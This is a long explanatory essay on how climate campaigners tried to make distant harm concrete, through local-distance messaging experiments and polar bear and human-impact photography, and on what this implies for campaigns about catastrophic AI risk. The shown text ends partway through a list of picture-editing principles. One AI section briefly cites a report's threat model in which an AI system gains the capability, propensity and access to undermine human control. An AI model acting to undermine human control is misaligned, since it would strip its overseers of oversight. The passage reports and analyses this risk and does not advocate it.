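# How climate campaigners made distant, diffuse harm concrete, and what carries over to advanced AI risk

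## Why climate change was hard to campaign on

Carbon dioxide from burning coal, oil and gas is warming the Earth. Governments have negotiated over the problem since the early 1990s, while environmental groups, scientists, small island states and, later, schoolchildren have campaigned for deeper cuts in emissions than governments were willing to make. Campaigning was hard partly because companies and countries that make money from fossil fuels opposed it, and partly because the harm is far removed from the emissions that cause it. Campaigners have spent decades looking for ways to make that harm visible, from photographs of polar bears to lawsuits against oil companies. People who fear a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar difficulty, so climate campaigns are an obvious place to look for methods.

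### From a power station to a flooded house

A coal-fired power station emits roughly one tonne of carbon dioxide for each megawatt-hour of electricity, about what an American household uses in a month. Winds mix that tonne through the whole atmosphere within a year or so, and it absorbs some of the heat that the Earth would otherwise lose to space. The upper ocean takes up much of the extra heat, which delays the warming of the air. Seawater expands as it warms, glaciers and ice sheets lose mass, and the air carries about 7% more water vapour per degree Celsius of warming, which makes heavy rain heavier. Years later, a storm drives the sea up an estuary on another continent, and the water floods someone's home because accumulated emissions have raised it higher than it would otherwise have been.

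Campaigners struggle to link a power station's emissions to harm at someone's home. The harm comes years later and often far away, many other sources contribute to it, and nobody can name the victims in advance.

Warming from a carbon dioxide emission peaks much sooner than many experts had supposed, but it lasts far longer than a decade. *Maximum warming occurs about one decade after a carbon dioxide emission* (Ricke and Caldeira, 2014) combined 15 models of the carbon cycle with 20 estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide and 20 models of how slowly the ocean heats, which gave 6,000 projections of the warming from a single pulse of the gas. In the median projection, the warming peaks 10.1 years after the emission, with a 90% range of 6.6 to 30.7 years. Ricke and Caldeira quote a former US energy secretary who thought the damage would stay hidden for at least fifty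 years, and they note that one of them had earlier spoken of several decades. For much larger pulses the peak comes later, though most of the warming still arrives early. A century after the emission, 82% of the peak warming remains in the median case. A person who cuts emissions can therefore expect to live to see some benefit, but failing to cut them also harms people born long afterwards. Sea level responds even more slowly, because deep water and ice sheets take centuries to adjust.

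Climate change was hard to campaign on partly because its causes and harms were often far apart. Campaigners against a poisoned river can show a reporter the outfall pipe and the sick children downstream in one afternoon. Climate campaigners can't trace a similar path from a power station to a flooded house, because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it is emitted. The people who would benefit from emissions cuts also often live under different governments from the people who would have to give something up, and can't vote in their elections.

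The arithmetic of contribution is worse. Ricke and Caldeira's median figure is a peak warming of 2.2 thousandths of a degree for every billion tonnes of carbon. A tonne of carbon makes about 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so one tonne of the gas warms the Earth by

2.2 × 10⁻³ °C ÷ (3.67 × 10⁹) ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹³ °C,

or a little over half a trillionth of a degree. Scale this up to a large station that emits ten million tonnes a year for forty years and the answer is still only about a quarter of a thousandth of a degree. Its owner can say, truthfully, that closing it would make no difference that anyone could detect. So can every other owner, and so can every driver and every household with a gas boiler.

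When coal is burned, nobody knows whose house will flood as a result. Even after a flood, the householder has little way of knowing whether emissions caused it, because storms flooded houses before people burned much coal. Emissions changed the odds of flooding, but scientists only learned to estimate by how much for particular events in this century. Campaigners didn't have those estimates when the first climate treaties were being negotiated.

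### What campaigns across borders usually need

Two American political scientists, Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink, gave the standard account of which causes travel well. In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998) they studied what they called transnational advocacy networks: groups in several countries that share information and press governments and companies from more than one side. Their cases ran from the nineteenth-century movement against slavery to campaigns on human rights in Latin America, tropical forests and violence against women. One kind of issue on which such networks organised most effectively was bodily harm to vulnerable people, especially where a short and clear causal chain led to someone responsible. (The other was legal equality of opportunity, which matters less here.)

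People across cultures share a revulsion at bodily injury more readily than they share most moral ideas. When the victims are vulnerable, it is harder to claim that they brought the harm on themselves. A short causal chain gives campaigners a target, someone who could stop the harm and whom the public can shame for not stopping. Keck and Sikkink illustrated this last point with the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. Activists managed to hold the World Bank responsible for what its dams and roads did to the people in their way, because the bank paid for those projects directly. They had far less success in blaming the IMF for hunger and food riots, where its loan conditions acted through a government, a budget and a market, and much of the process was out of sight.

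Climate change looks more like the second case, but with a longer causal chain. It physically harms people through heat, hunger and drowning, but people died of all three before, and death certificates usually record a heart attack without mentioning the heatwave. Many of those most exposed are poor, very old or very young, so climate change passes the test of vulnerability in aggregate, though campaigners lack a particular victim to point to. The chain has at least half a dozen links, and opponents can dispute any of them by pointing to natural cycles, bad drainage or the council that allowed building on a flood plain. Responsibility is also spread across a large number of people, including the campaign's audience. Unlike people reading about torture, people reading about emissions probably contribute to the harm themselves, for example by driving to work.

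Keck and Sikkink compared cases, many of them well-known campaigns, so their finding describes a tendency. It has at least one exception, the campaign to protect the ozone layer. The damage harmed people through a complicated chain of chemistry, and no doctor could trace a skin cancer to a particular spray can, yet governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to cut the chemicals responsible. Only a few companies made those chemicals, and substitutes were within reach. That suggests a campaign can succeed despite a long causal chain if a small, identifiable group is responsible for the harm, and several of the techniques that climate campaigners later tried amount to a search for such a group.

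### Catastrophic AI risk and present AI harm

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or lasting loss of human control. Forecasters need something they can count, so the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* sets the threshold at the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population. Present AI harm is damage from AI that has already occurred, such as a fraud, a lost job or a death linked to a chatbot. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which drew on over 100 experts, describes the use of AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual sexual images as well documented, though systematic figures on how common it is are scarce. The report's evidence on jobs, which stopped in late 2025, was mixed. National studies in the United States and Denmark found no effect on total employment,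 while other studies found falling employment among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations.

Campaigners on catastrophic AI risk can't point to named victims, as campaigners on present harms can, because the catastrophe has never happened. In this respect their task is harder than that of climate campaigners, who began when the world had already measurably warmed. They have to argue from a series of steps that are each disputed. According to Bengio and colleagues, for humans to lose control, an AI system would need the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use it that way, and a deployment that gave it the access to do so. Experts disagree about whether extinction by this route is plausible. Those who think it implausible argue that systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch them first.

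Estimates of existential risk from AI vary widely. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the probability that future advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, which a minority with very high estimates pulled up. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard University, attendees gave a mean of 50.5% on a similar question, though they had chosen to attend and the wording differed somewhat. Estimates from language models vary far less than people's. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a median of 10.0% across 241 models, with nine-tenths of the answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. Since the models learned from much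 the same text, their agreement is weak evidence of the size of the risk.

One of the four gaps is narrower for AI. According to Bengio and colleagues, building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so the contributors at the frontier are few and well known. The ozone treaty suggests that this could help campaigners considerably. But extinction is an odd subject for a campaign because it threatens everyone alike. Keck and Sikkink's networks spoke for vulnerable people, and campaigners against extinction have no especially vulnerable group to speak for.

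### The ladder of outcomes

Campaigners and researchers both say that a message "works" when they mean quite different things by it. Five outcomes need separating:

1. **Belief.** A person accepts that the harm is real, or could be, and that human choices cause it.
2. **Worry.** The person minds about it.
3. **Policy support.** The person favours a measure, such as a carbon tax, when a pollster asks.
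4. **Costly action.** The person gives up time, money or comfort, for instance by marching, donating or switching votes.
5. **Law or policy.** A parliament, court, regulator or treaty body changes a rule that binds the people causing the harm.

A gain low on the ladder may not lead to gains on the rungs above. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports the best test of this, an experiment that tried 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A control group read a passage of literature instead. The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share climate information on social media, and willingness to make a small but real sacrifice. For the last measure, participants could search up to eight pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second one,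 and each page they finished paid for a tree.

A different exercise had the largest effect on each of the first three measures. Making climate change feel closer to home raised belief most, by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised policy support most, by 2.6 points. Material meant to provoke negative emotions raised willingness to share most, by 12.1%. None of the exercises increased tree planting, and several reduced it, including these three.

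Sometimes a message had opposite effects on different measures in the same group. Among participants who were initially doubtful about climate change, the negative material increased willingness to share a post but reduced support for climate policy, so a campaign that measured only shares would have judged the material successful.

The fall in tree planting is partly explained by time. The exercises that reduced it also took the longest, and people who have spent ten minutes on a survey may not want to spend ten more on columns of digits. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time in an exploratory analysis, five messages increased planting. But time is also limited outside experiments, where someone who spends an evening at a film about melting ice can't spend it knocking on doors.

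*Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations* examines three messages about what other people think and do, and finds similarly uneven effects. None of the messages changed belief, one raised policy support, and two raised sharing, but one of those two also reduced tree planting. The messages and measures match the tournament's, so this is better read as a closer look at the same findings than as independent confirmation.

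People who believe in climate change often don't act on it, most plainly because action demands more of them than agreeing with a survey item. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* puts belief that the climate is changing at about 72% in the United States and 85% worldwide, and notes that many of these people take no action. A campaign that persuades the rest may just add more people who agree but don't act. Action also has to compete with habit. According to *Not evolved to save the planet, yet capable to promote pro-environmental action*, a synthesis of ten meta-analyses covering 430 studies found that interventions raised sustainable behaviour by only 2 to 7% over control groups. Even such modest results are scarce, because researchers often only ask people what they intend to do. In *Communicating the health implications of global environmental change*,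 a review of health messages about the environment, only 10 of the 24 studies that assessed behaviour observed what people did.

Whether a climate law passes depends on things no message experiment can capture, such as who holds office and how well opponents have organised. Public support also matters. Vlasceanu and colleagues cite research in which it was the top predictor of whether governments adopt climate policies, although this does not show that two more points of support would have passed any particular bill. Campaigns can also succeed without a shift in public opinion, as when a court orders a government to cut emissions or a bloc of small states wins a clause in a treaty. A technique that does not change public belief may therefore still be a good one if it was aimed at judges or negotiators.

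Somebody working on AI would want to know both which rung a climate technique reached and what it needed in order to work. It may have needed a visible victim, whom a photographer could find or a lawyer could represent. It may have needed a measured baseline, like the temperature records that go back to the nineteenth century and let anyone see that a summer was abnormal. Or it may have needed a causal model that people trust. In nine out of ten of Ricke and Caldeira's 6,000 histories, a billion tonnes of carbon caused peak warming of between 1.6 and 2.9 thousandths of a degree. The underlying models could share an error, but nothing comparable exists for the probability that humans lose control of AI. Some techniques also needed a speaker with moral standing, someone with a recognised claim to be heard because they are exposed to a harm they did little to cause. An islander has that claim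 against a coal exporter, but it is not obvious who has it against an AI company when the feared disaster has not yet hurt anybody.

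## Making climate change feel near: the psychological distance experiments

Since the late 2000s, guides to climate communication have advised campaigners to talk about the effects warming is already having locally. The reasoning is that people neglect climate change because it feels far away and will do more about it once it feels close. Psychologists have since tested this advice in dozens of experiments. Making climate change feel closer can slightly raise belief in it, but has not reliably made people more willing to act.

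### Construal level theory

The advice draws on construal level theory, which the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope developed from the late 1990s. They started from the fact that people directly experience only what is happening to them, here and now, and have to picture everything else. What people picture can be psychologically distant in four ways: it can be far away (spatial distance), be far off in the past or future (temporal distance), affect people unlike them (social distance), or seem unlikely or uncertain (hypothetical distance). According to the theory, the four tend to go together, so an event in a remote country also seems further off in time.

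People picture distant things more abstractly than near ones. Someone who expects a flood in their own street tomorrow thinks of sandbags and where to park the car, while someone thinking about floods in 2080 probably pictures little more than "disaster". This difference affects what information people use to make decisions. *"Proximising" Climate Change Reconsidered* (Brügger, Morton and Dessai, 2016) describes an experiment in which people judged a policy from either a near or a distant perspective. Those with the near perspective relied largely on circumstantial details, such as other people's opinions, while those with the distant perspective relied on their broader values.

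The theory concerns what people base decisions on, not whether they do more about near things. Campaigners added the inference that people will act if climate change is made local. Distance may even help, because people who think about the far future find it easier to choose in line with their principles. Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2012), in *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change*, point out that research on goals gives the campaigners' advice more support. People with a specific goal perform better than people told only to do their best, and people think about near things in more specific detail.

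### Many people already saw climate change as near

Campaigners who followed the advice assumed that climate change felt distant to most people. Spence and colleagues checked this with a face-to-face survey of 1,822 people in Great Britain in early 2010. On average, respondents saw climate change as fairly near in place, time and likelihood. Their answers on the social dimension were mixed, since they expected developing countries to suffer most but also expected effects on people like themselves. Brügger and colleagues, summarizing the survey, report that roughly 40–50% of respondents saw climate change as close on various dimensions.

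People who felt closer to climate change were generally more concerned about it, and concern explained much of the link between closeness and willingness to use less energy. But respondents who thought that developing countries would bear the worst effects were also more prepared to act, perhaps because they saw harm to poorer strangers as unjust.

The most direct challenge to the advice came from van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023), who reviewed opinion polls, correlational studies and experiments in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*. They found from 27 polls that most people see climate change as happening now and nearby. Reynolds (2024) gives some of the figures in *Do we really think climate change is a distant threat?* In one poll, 82% of European, 76% of American and 98% of Chinese respondents said climate change affected their everyday lives,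 but in a British poll only 21% thought it had already affected them significantly. The psychologist Ben Newell notes in UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* that as early as 1997, almost half of American respondents thought climate change was under way.

The gap between 82% and 21% shows how much the result depends on the question asked. A hot summer might count as an effect on everyday life without counting as a significant one. People also still tend to think that climate change will harm others more than themselves. *Values interact with psychological distance and eco-anxiety to promote climate engagement* (2025) reports that this tendency has persisted in the United States despite considerable damage to American communities. So the campaigners were partly right about a gap between self and others, but they were wrong to suppose that most people think of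 climate change as a problem for a future century.

### Near and far versions of the same message

An experiment can test the advice more directly than a survey by giving some people a near version of a message and others a distant one. In 2016 Brügger and colleagues knew of only four such tests on climate change. In one, British students saw a text, a flood map and photographs about either the United Kingdom or continental Europe, and the two groups ended up with the same attitudes to cutting emissions. Two American experiments also found no overall effect. In the fourth, Canadians who saw a poster about local effects became more engaged than people who saw no poster. But the researchers didn't directly compare the local posters with the distant one, and the local posters also covered forest fires and beetle infestations, while the distant one covered only sea level.

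Brügger and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. They expected that making climate change feel closer would not change people's average willingness to act, but would change what that willingness depended on. Fear should have more influence on people with a near perspective because it is an immediate and concrete reaction, while scepticism about climate change should have more influence on people with a distant perspective because it is a set of general beliefs.

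In the first experiment, 80 psychology students read a text that referred three times either to the UK or to the whole world. Support for policies to cut emissions averaged 3.58 out of 5 after the UK text and 3.54 after the global one, and intentions to cut one's own emissions averaged 3.43 after both. The two groups differed in whether fear or scepticism was associated with their judgements of risk. Among readers of the UK text, those who felt more fear thought the risks more likely (a standardised slope of 0.34), while scepticism had no detectable association. Among readers of the global text, the more sceptical students thought the risks less likely (−0.58), and fear had no detectable association. This difference between the groups did not appear for personal intentions, which were associated with scepticism in both.

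The difference between the groups may have come from the questions, because the near group rated risks to the place where they lived and the distant group rated risks to the world. The near text also did not make students think more concretely, at least on a test that asked them to sort 30 effects of climate change into categories.

For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 330 UK residents and wrote texts that named near or distant places more than 20 times. They also tried to control how afraid participants felt by showing each of them one of two videos about the same consequences. The frightening version had dramatic music, thunder and cow carcasses on parched ground, while the calmer one had neutral music and live sheep with no grass to eat. The frightening video did scare people more. If closeness makes people act on their fear, this video should have influenced readers of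 the near text more, but it didn't on any outcome. The expected pattern returned only when the researchers analysed how much fear participants reported instead of which video they had watched. Reported fear predicted intentions to act more strongly after the near text (0.37) than after the distant one (0.15). Average policy support was again the same, at 3.37 and 3.36, though readers of the near text saw somewhat more risk to themselves and their area.

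Because participants reported their fear rather than being randomly assigned to feel it, a link between fear and willingness to act may have another cause. People strongly attached to the place where they live, for example, may be both more frightened by a local threat and readier to act on it. The two experiments are therefore good evidence that changing "the world" to "the UK" alone doesn't raise willingness to act, but only suggestive evidence that closeness shifts people from scepticism to fear.

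In *The Future is Now*, one of the more encouraging studies, Jones, Hine and Marks (2017) showed 333 Australians either a near or a distant version of a message about climate change. People who saw the near version were more concerned and had stronger intentions to cut emissions. They also felt climate change was closer in place, likelihood and the kind of people affected, but not in time. Likelihood and the kind of people affected seemed to account for the effect, but place didn't, which fits poorly with advice that is mostly about place. Since everyone saw one version or the other, the distant message may have caused part of the difference by putting people off.

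### What the reviews found

Reviewers disagree about what the research shows overall. Maiella and colleagues (2020), in *The Psychological Distance and Climate Change*, reviewed 19 articles and concluded that people are generally more willing to act when climate change feels near and concrete, though they noted several studies that found otherwise. Keller, Marsh and colleagues (2022), in *A systematic review of the psychological distance of climate change*, reviewed 84 studies, including 51 experiments, and found no consistent effect of closeness on behaviour or policy support. Van Valkengoed and colleagues' second finding, from correlational studies, was that people who see climate change as distant don't necessarily do less about it, and sometimes do more. Their third, from the 30 experimental studies, was that attempts to reduce distance did not reliably increase climate action.

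Part of the disagreement comes from mixing surveys with experiments. A survey may find that people who feel close to climate change do more about it, but they may feel close because they already care and follow the news. *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior* (2025), a study of long-distance hikers affected by wildfires, cautions that such a link does not guarantee that a campaign to reduce distance will lead to action.

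A near message might fail for several reasons. Keller and colleagues discuss earlier work by Brügger in which information about nearby effects increased perceived risk and willingness to act, but people also disliked the information, and that dislike lowered both. Closeness may also need to be combined with another message. Maiella and colleagues describe an experiment on 147 Canadian students in which making a future date feel close had no effect on its own, and neither did a message about what other people do. The two together raised both the students' intentions and the behaviour they reported some weeks later.

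A third possibility is that local worry leads people to protect themselves. A survey of 490 New Zealand farmers, also in Maiella and colleagues' review, found that past experience of the climate made them more worried about local water and temperature, and that this worry led them to adapt their farms. Adapting is a sensible response to drought, but it doesn't reduce emissions. Campaigners who make a local threat vivid may therefore lead people to buy flood insurance rather than support a carbon tax.

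### The distance exercise in 63 countries

Most of these experiments were small, and nearly all took place in rich Western countries. Vlasceanu and colleagues ran a large experiment across 63 countries, and it tested a much more thorough treatment than a text with the place names changed. Donald Hine, one of the researchers behind the Australian study, helped to design it. Participants first read that humans were undoubtedly the main driver of climate change and that it was already affecting every region. They then read about two recent disasters in their own part of the world, which for Americans were the 2021 heatwave and the hurricanes Harvey and Irma. Next they ticked the areas of life that climate change affects, from food production to mental health, and learned that it affects all of those listed. Finally, they wrote a few sentences on what the consequences would mean for them, their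 family and their community, as if it were happening that day.

The researchers collected the data between July 2022 and July 2023, mostly through online panels. Of the participants who finished, they kept the roughly 70% who passed the attention checks and a practice round of the tree-planting task. Not all the samples were representative, but 73.6% of participants came from samples that matched the national population on at least one characteristic, such as age or gender.

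The exercise raised belief by 2.3 points, with a 94% credible range of 1.6 to 2.9. Belief already stood at 85.7 on a 100-point scale, so the gain closed about a sixth of the remaining gap. The gain was largest among people who were unsure, but belief rose even among sceptics. The exercise also increased support for climate policies, though hardly at all among sceptics. Willingness to share information rose after the exercise, as it generally did after the other messages. The exercise was not among the five messages that increased tree planting once the results were adjusted for time.

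The exercise as a whole raised belief in climate change, but it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from making climate change feel closer. Participants in the distance group had just read that human activities are causing climate change, in almost the same words as one of the four statements used to measure belief. The exercise also covered disasters and casualties and included a writing task, and none of the four main outcomes measured how close climate change felt.

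Writing a letter to a future generation raised policy support most, though the exercise hardly mentioned local effects. Participants thought of a child under five, imagined that child as a 30-year-old with a family in about 2055, and wrote a letter for the family to open then. They were asked to describe what they had done, and still wanted to do, to leave a healthy planet, and how they hoped to be remembered. Writing the letter increased support at nearly every level of initial belief, including among people who doubted climate change, on whom the distance exercise had little effect.

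*Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* (2025) counts both results in favour of reducing distance, on the grounds that the letter brings future people socially closer. Keller and colleagues report some evidence for this reading from an earlier American experiment, in which writing to a future generation made the year 2050 feel closer than writing an essay about climate change did. But people writing the letter also have to account for themselves to a child they know. Someone who has just written that they did their best may want to sound consistent when answering a survey question about carbon taxes two minutes later.

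Work published in 2025 has not settled the matter. *Cognition in Climate Change* still presents distance as one of the main barriers to action, while the study of hikers found little evidence that reducing it works on its own. A later tournament of messages, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, found that telling people the size of their own carbon footprint, another popular way of making climate change feel personal, did not change their behaviour.

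### Were the experiments too weak?

Defenders of the advice can reply that many experiments didn't test it because they never made climate change feel close, which is true of some. Keller and colleagues found 23 experiments that presented near or distant effects and checked whether this changed how close climate change felt or how concretely people thought. Thirteen succeeded, seven succeeded in part and three failed. Many others included no check. In *Whose house is on fire*, Seger, Burkardt and colleagues also found that presenting climate change as closer in time, or as affecting people more like the participants, had inconsistent effects on how distant it felt.

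The measures were poor too. In the studies that Keller and colleagues reviewed, the "distant" future could be ten years away or the end of the century, and "local" could mean a neighbourhood or a whole country. Some questionnaires asked whether the effects of climate change were mostly far away. Someone who thinks the effects are everywhere sees climate change as near, but has no good way to answer that question.

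Weak treatments are not the whole explanation, because even experiments that made climate change feel close don't consistently show a benefit. Two British experiments in Keller and colleagues' tables shifted perceived distance by close to a full standard deviation, a large change. Intentions to act rose in the one with 152 participants. In the other, with 508, the text that presented climate change as near made the subject seem more relevant, but the review records no significant effect on intentions. In an American experiment, participants scrolled across a map from home to the Maldives. Changing the map's scale made the islands feel nearer but did not change support for climate policy. Only three of the experiments in which a message presenting climate change as near raised intentions also made it feel closer.

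A message can also affect part of the audience even when its average effect is zero. In several American experiments, conservatives supported climate policy less after a message about distant effects, while most participants supported it after a message about near ones, whatever their politics. These results are probably the best remaining argument for local messages, at least in the United States.

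The theory may fit climate change badly. When British schoolchildren aged 10 to 12 wrote questions for experts, they placed current effects further away than future ones. American engineering students also expected to be among the last to suffer. If "now" means "somewhere else" to people in rich countries, campaigners who make climate change seem more immediate may also make it seem more foreign. The whole theory depends on a link between psychological distance and abstract thinking, but Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Climate Change From a Distance*, compared two scales of distance and found that neither was strongly related to how abstractly people thought. Weak treatments and bad questionnaires explain some of the failures, but the advice would have worked better by now if closeness strongly influenced action.

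### When the harm is not yet present

When psychologists ran these experiments, much of the public already saw climate change as real and under way, so messages had limited room to make it feel closer. Messages about catastrophic AI risk may have more room to do this if people regard the danger as remote or imaginary. The 63-country experiment suggests that belief would rise most among people who are unsure. Policy support is less likely to rise, because the distance exercise did little to increase it among people who doubted climate change.

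The relative importance of the four distances also differs for AI. The main uncertainty about climate change is where and when it will strike, whereas people dispute whether catastrophic AI risk will happen at all. Likelihood was one of the two dimensions that seemed to matter in the Australian experiment, so an AI campaign has reason to work on that first. It can't use two recent disasters from the participant's own region, as the 63-country exercise did. A campaigner can point to a fraud or a lost job, but someone who worries about losing a job to AI may respond as the farmers did to drought, by retraining, and feel no need to support limits on the most advanced systems.

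If Brügger and colleagues are right about fear and scepticism, frightening stories about AI would also have little influence on people who see the danger as distant. Those people would judge the danger by their general beliefs, such as whether experts tend to exaggerate, so a campaign would have to address those beliefs before fear could help.

The letter to a future person is the easier of the two exercises to adapt because it doesn't require a disaster to have already happened. But to follow its instructions, the writer must have done something worth reporting. On climate, most people can mention recycling a bottle or voting for a green party, but few have yet done anything about advanced AI. A campaign using the letter would first have to give them something to do.

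## From polar bears to human faces: photographs of climate change

While guides to climate communication were advising campaigners to talk about local effects, the best-known image of climate change was the polar bear, an animal that hardly anyone outside the Arctic will ever encounter. It helped people recognise the subject, but critics complained that it made warming look remote and gave viewers nothing to do. In 2017 a video of a starving bear also started an argument over whether warming had harmed that bear at all. Picture editors have since turned to images of people in floods, fires and heatwaves, which do better in some tests but have drawbacks of their own.

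### How the polar bear became the emblem

Polar bears hunt seals from sea ice and live off their fat when it melts, so a longer summer means a longer fast. Andrew Derocher, a Canadian biologist, was among the first to describe the danger, in a 1993 paper. The press took little notice until 2004, when he co-wrote a paper concluding that the bears were unlikely to survive if the sea ice disappeared completely, and a major assessment of Arctic warming followed a few months later. Derocher told the environmental news site Grist that "nobody wants to snuggle up to a little fluffy polar cod doll," though warming also threatens that small fish, on which the Arctic's seals, whales and birds rely.

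Readers of *National Geographic* had learned to identify with polar bears before the magazine showed the animals in danger. In *Bearing Witness?*, Born (2018) analysed 72 pictures of polar bears that the magazine published between 1992 and 2012. Until about 2004 the magazine favoured close-ups of mothers with cubs, or of single bears that looked sad or thoughtful, which encouraged readers to see them as almost human. In 2005 it began to show bears from further away and in colder colours, as part of a threatened Arctic. Family scenes then almost disappeared, and bears stood on shrinking ice under titles such as "On Thin Ice".

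Born's three phases are based on a close reading of one magazine, so they explain how the picture acquired its meaning better than they explain how readers reacted to it. Born also points out that a bear on an ice floe is usually in no immediate danger. The picture is therefore misleading about the individual bear, although there is good evidence that sea ice loss threatens the species.

Wildlife charities supplied many of the pictures. Corner (2017), in *Changing images for a changing climate*, interviewed Paul Sunters, who managed photographs for WWF for almost 15 years. In 2002 British picture editors mostly asked Sunters for cracked earth and dried-up rivers. By 2006 Canon was sponsoring WWF's photography and its polar bear tracking project, and the charity suddenly had far more and better pictures of bears. Greenpeace was using so many bear pictures that Sunters sometimes checked whether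 it had already used a particular one. WWF also sent a photographer to Uganda, Mongolia and the Sundarbans to record how climate change was affecting people's lives, but newspapers showed little interest.

Corner, Webster and colleagues write in *Climate Visuals* that activists chose the polar bear as an emblem in the 1980s. Sunters's memory of 2002 makes that hard to believe, at least as the whole story. Several groups, including lawyers, seem to have made the bear an emblem, each for their own reasons. In 2005 environmental groups petitioned the US government to list the polar bear as threatened, partly, according to Born, to make the Bush administration confront climate science. After several lawsuits, the government listed it in 2008. That was a change in law, the highest rung on the ladder of outcomes, but President Bush said that the Endangered Species Act was "never meant to regulate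 global climate change".

### The starving bear of 2017

In August 2017 the photographers Paul Nicklen and Cristina Mittermeier, who had founded the ocean conservation group SeaLegacy, found and filmed an emaciated polar bear on Somerset Island in Nunavut, Canada. In their video, the bear drags one hind leg, rummages in a bin that Inuit fishers use in season, finds nothing and collapses (Gibbens, 2017, *Heart-Wrenching Video Shows Starving Polar Bear on Iceless Land*).

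Nicklen posted the video that December with the words "This is what starvation looks like". *National Geographic* republished it with the opening caption "This is what climate change looks like", and it became the most-viewed video on the magazine's website. Mittermeier (2018), in *Starving-Polar-Bear Photographer Recalls What Went Wrong*, estimates that the footage reached 2.5 billion people. That is about a third of humanity, so the figure probably counts everyone who might have come across the story. Eye on the Arctic's *National Geographic polar bear apology proves colonialist attitudes towards Inuit remain* (2018) gives a firmer number, 1.6 million views on the magazine's YouTube channel.

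Nobody knew why the bear was starving. Holland, in *Did Climate Change Kill a Polar Bear?*, reports the objections of Jeff Higdon, an Arctic wildlife biologist. Higdon noted that bear numbers in the region were thought to be stable and that the sea there is normally free of ice for part of the year. He speculated that the bear had bone cancer, and said that SeaLegacy should have called a conservation officer to have it put down and examined. Leo Ikakhik, who monitors polar bears in Nunavut, also suspected illness, age or injury. But Gibbens (2017), in *Your Questions About Our Starving Polar Bear Video Answered*, notes that the bear had no visible wounds and that bears in areas of seasonal ice are among those most at risk. These facts make warming a possible cause without ruling out the others.

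In Science Feedback's *National Geographic video of starving polar bear should have clarified uncertain link*, Steven Amstrup, chief scientist of the charity Polar Bears International, gave the clearest account of the mistake. Starvation is the main cause of death among wild polar bears even without warming. Warming will increase the number that starve, but no one can tell from that increase which of them would otherwise have lived. Nor can the householder with a flooded living room tell from a rise in flooding whether the room would have flooded anyway.

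*National Geographic* changed the caption in June 2018 and admitted that it had gone "too far". Mittermeier wrote that the team had been looking for "a picture that foretold the future". By then people who deny climate change were citing the video as an example of environmentalists exaggerating. Some also turned Higdon's guess about cancer into a general claim that climate change wasn't killing bears. Higdon told Holland that this was his biggest regret.

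The dispute also damaged relations with the people who live alongside the bears. Mittermeier responded to Ikakhik by saying that Inuit made a lot of money from trophy hunting and had an interest in calling the bears healthy. Madeleine Redfern, the mayor of Nunavut's capital, replied that Inuit communities kept more than 90% of their hunting permits for their own use, largely for meat. When Mittermeier's 2018 article again left out the Inuit, Redfern told Eye on the Arctic that such stories influence policy at their expense. Ikakhik accepted that the climate was changing and that bears were eating differently because of it, and he could have told SeaLegacy what was wrong with the caption.

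### What the bear leaves out

A photograph can suggest that one thing caused another but, unlike a sentence, cannot state it. Viewers have to work out the cause from loose clues, as *Engaging with Climate Change Imagery* (O'Neill, 2017) explains. A picture of a bear on melting ice shows no power station or oil company. Born adds that it shows no people either, although people live in the Arctic and many others elsewhere are already suffering from climate change. Kate Manzo, who studies images and international development at Newcastle University, doubted in an interview with Grist that a single picture of a polar bear could convey a global problem.

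Researchers have also asked whether frightening or sad pictures make people feel able to act. In *Fear Won't Do It*, O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole (2009) concluded from two studies that fearful images attract attention but generally fail to get people personally involved. Pictures connected with everyday concerns tended to involve people more. In *On the Use of Imagery for Climate Change Engagement*, O'Neill, Boykoff and colleagues asked volunteers in Australia, Britain and the United States to sort newspaper pictures twice, once by how important each made climate change feel and once by how able to act it made them feel. Pictures of floods and melting ice made the problem feel important but left people feeling less able to act. Pictures of solar panels and home insulation had nearly the opposite effect. The polar bear made climate change feel fairly important but did not help people feel able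 to act. Another team got much the same results in Germany, Austria and Switzerland.

In a larger American experiment by Hart and Feldman, which O'Neill describes, people read mocked-up news stories with different pictures. Unlike in the sorting exercise, a photograph of a flood affected neither how important people thought climate change was nor how able they felt to act. The sorting exercise may have exaggerated the differences between pictures, because it made people compare dozens of them, whereas someone reading the news usually sees one. Pictures of solar panels did make people feel more able to act, but Hart and Feldman tested them only beside a text about possible actions.

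*Beyond polar bears* (Manzo, 2010) proposes images of solutions, such as wind turbines, as a remedy. Manzo accepted that these images might move fewer people at first but hoped they would lead to deeper commitment. That is a reasonable guess, but the sorting studies can't confirm it because they measured people's feelings only once.

### Climate Visuals and its seven principles

Climate Outreach, a British charity, tried to turn this research into advice that a picture editor could use. Corner and colleagues first held four discussion groups in London and Berlin, with 32 people in all, and showed them dozens of photographs. They then surveyed 3,014 people in Britain, Germany and the United States. Each person saw six pictures of either causes, impacts or solutions and answered ten questions about each, including whether they understood it and whether it made them want to change their behaviour.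 The charity published seven principles in January 2016:

1. Show real people, not staged scenes.
2. Tell new stories.
3. Show causes at scale, such as a jammed motorway instead of one driver.
4. Use the emotional power of climate impacts, and give people something to do about them.
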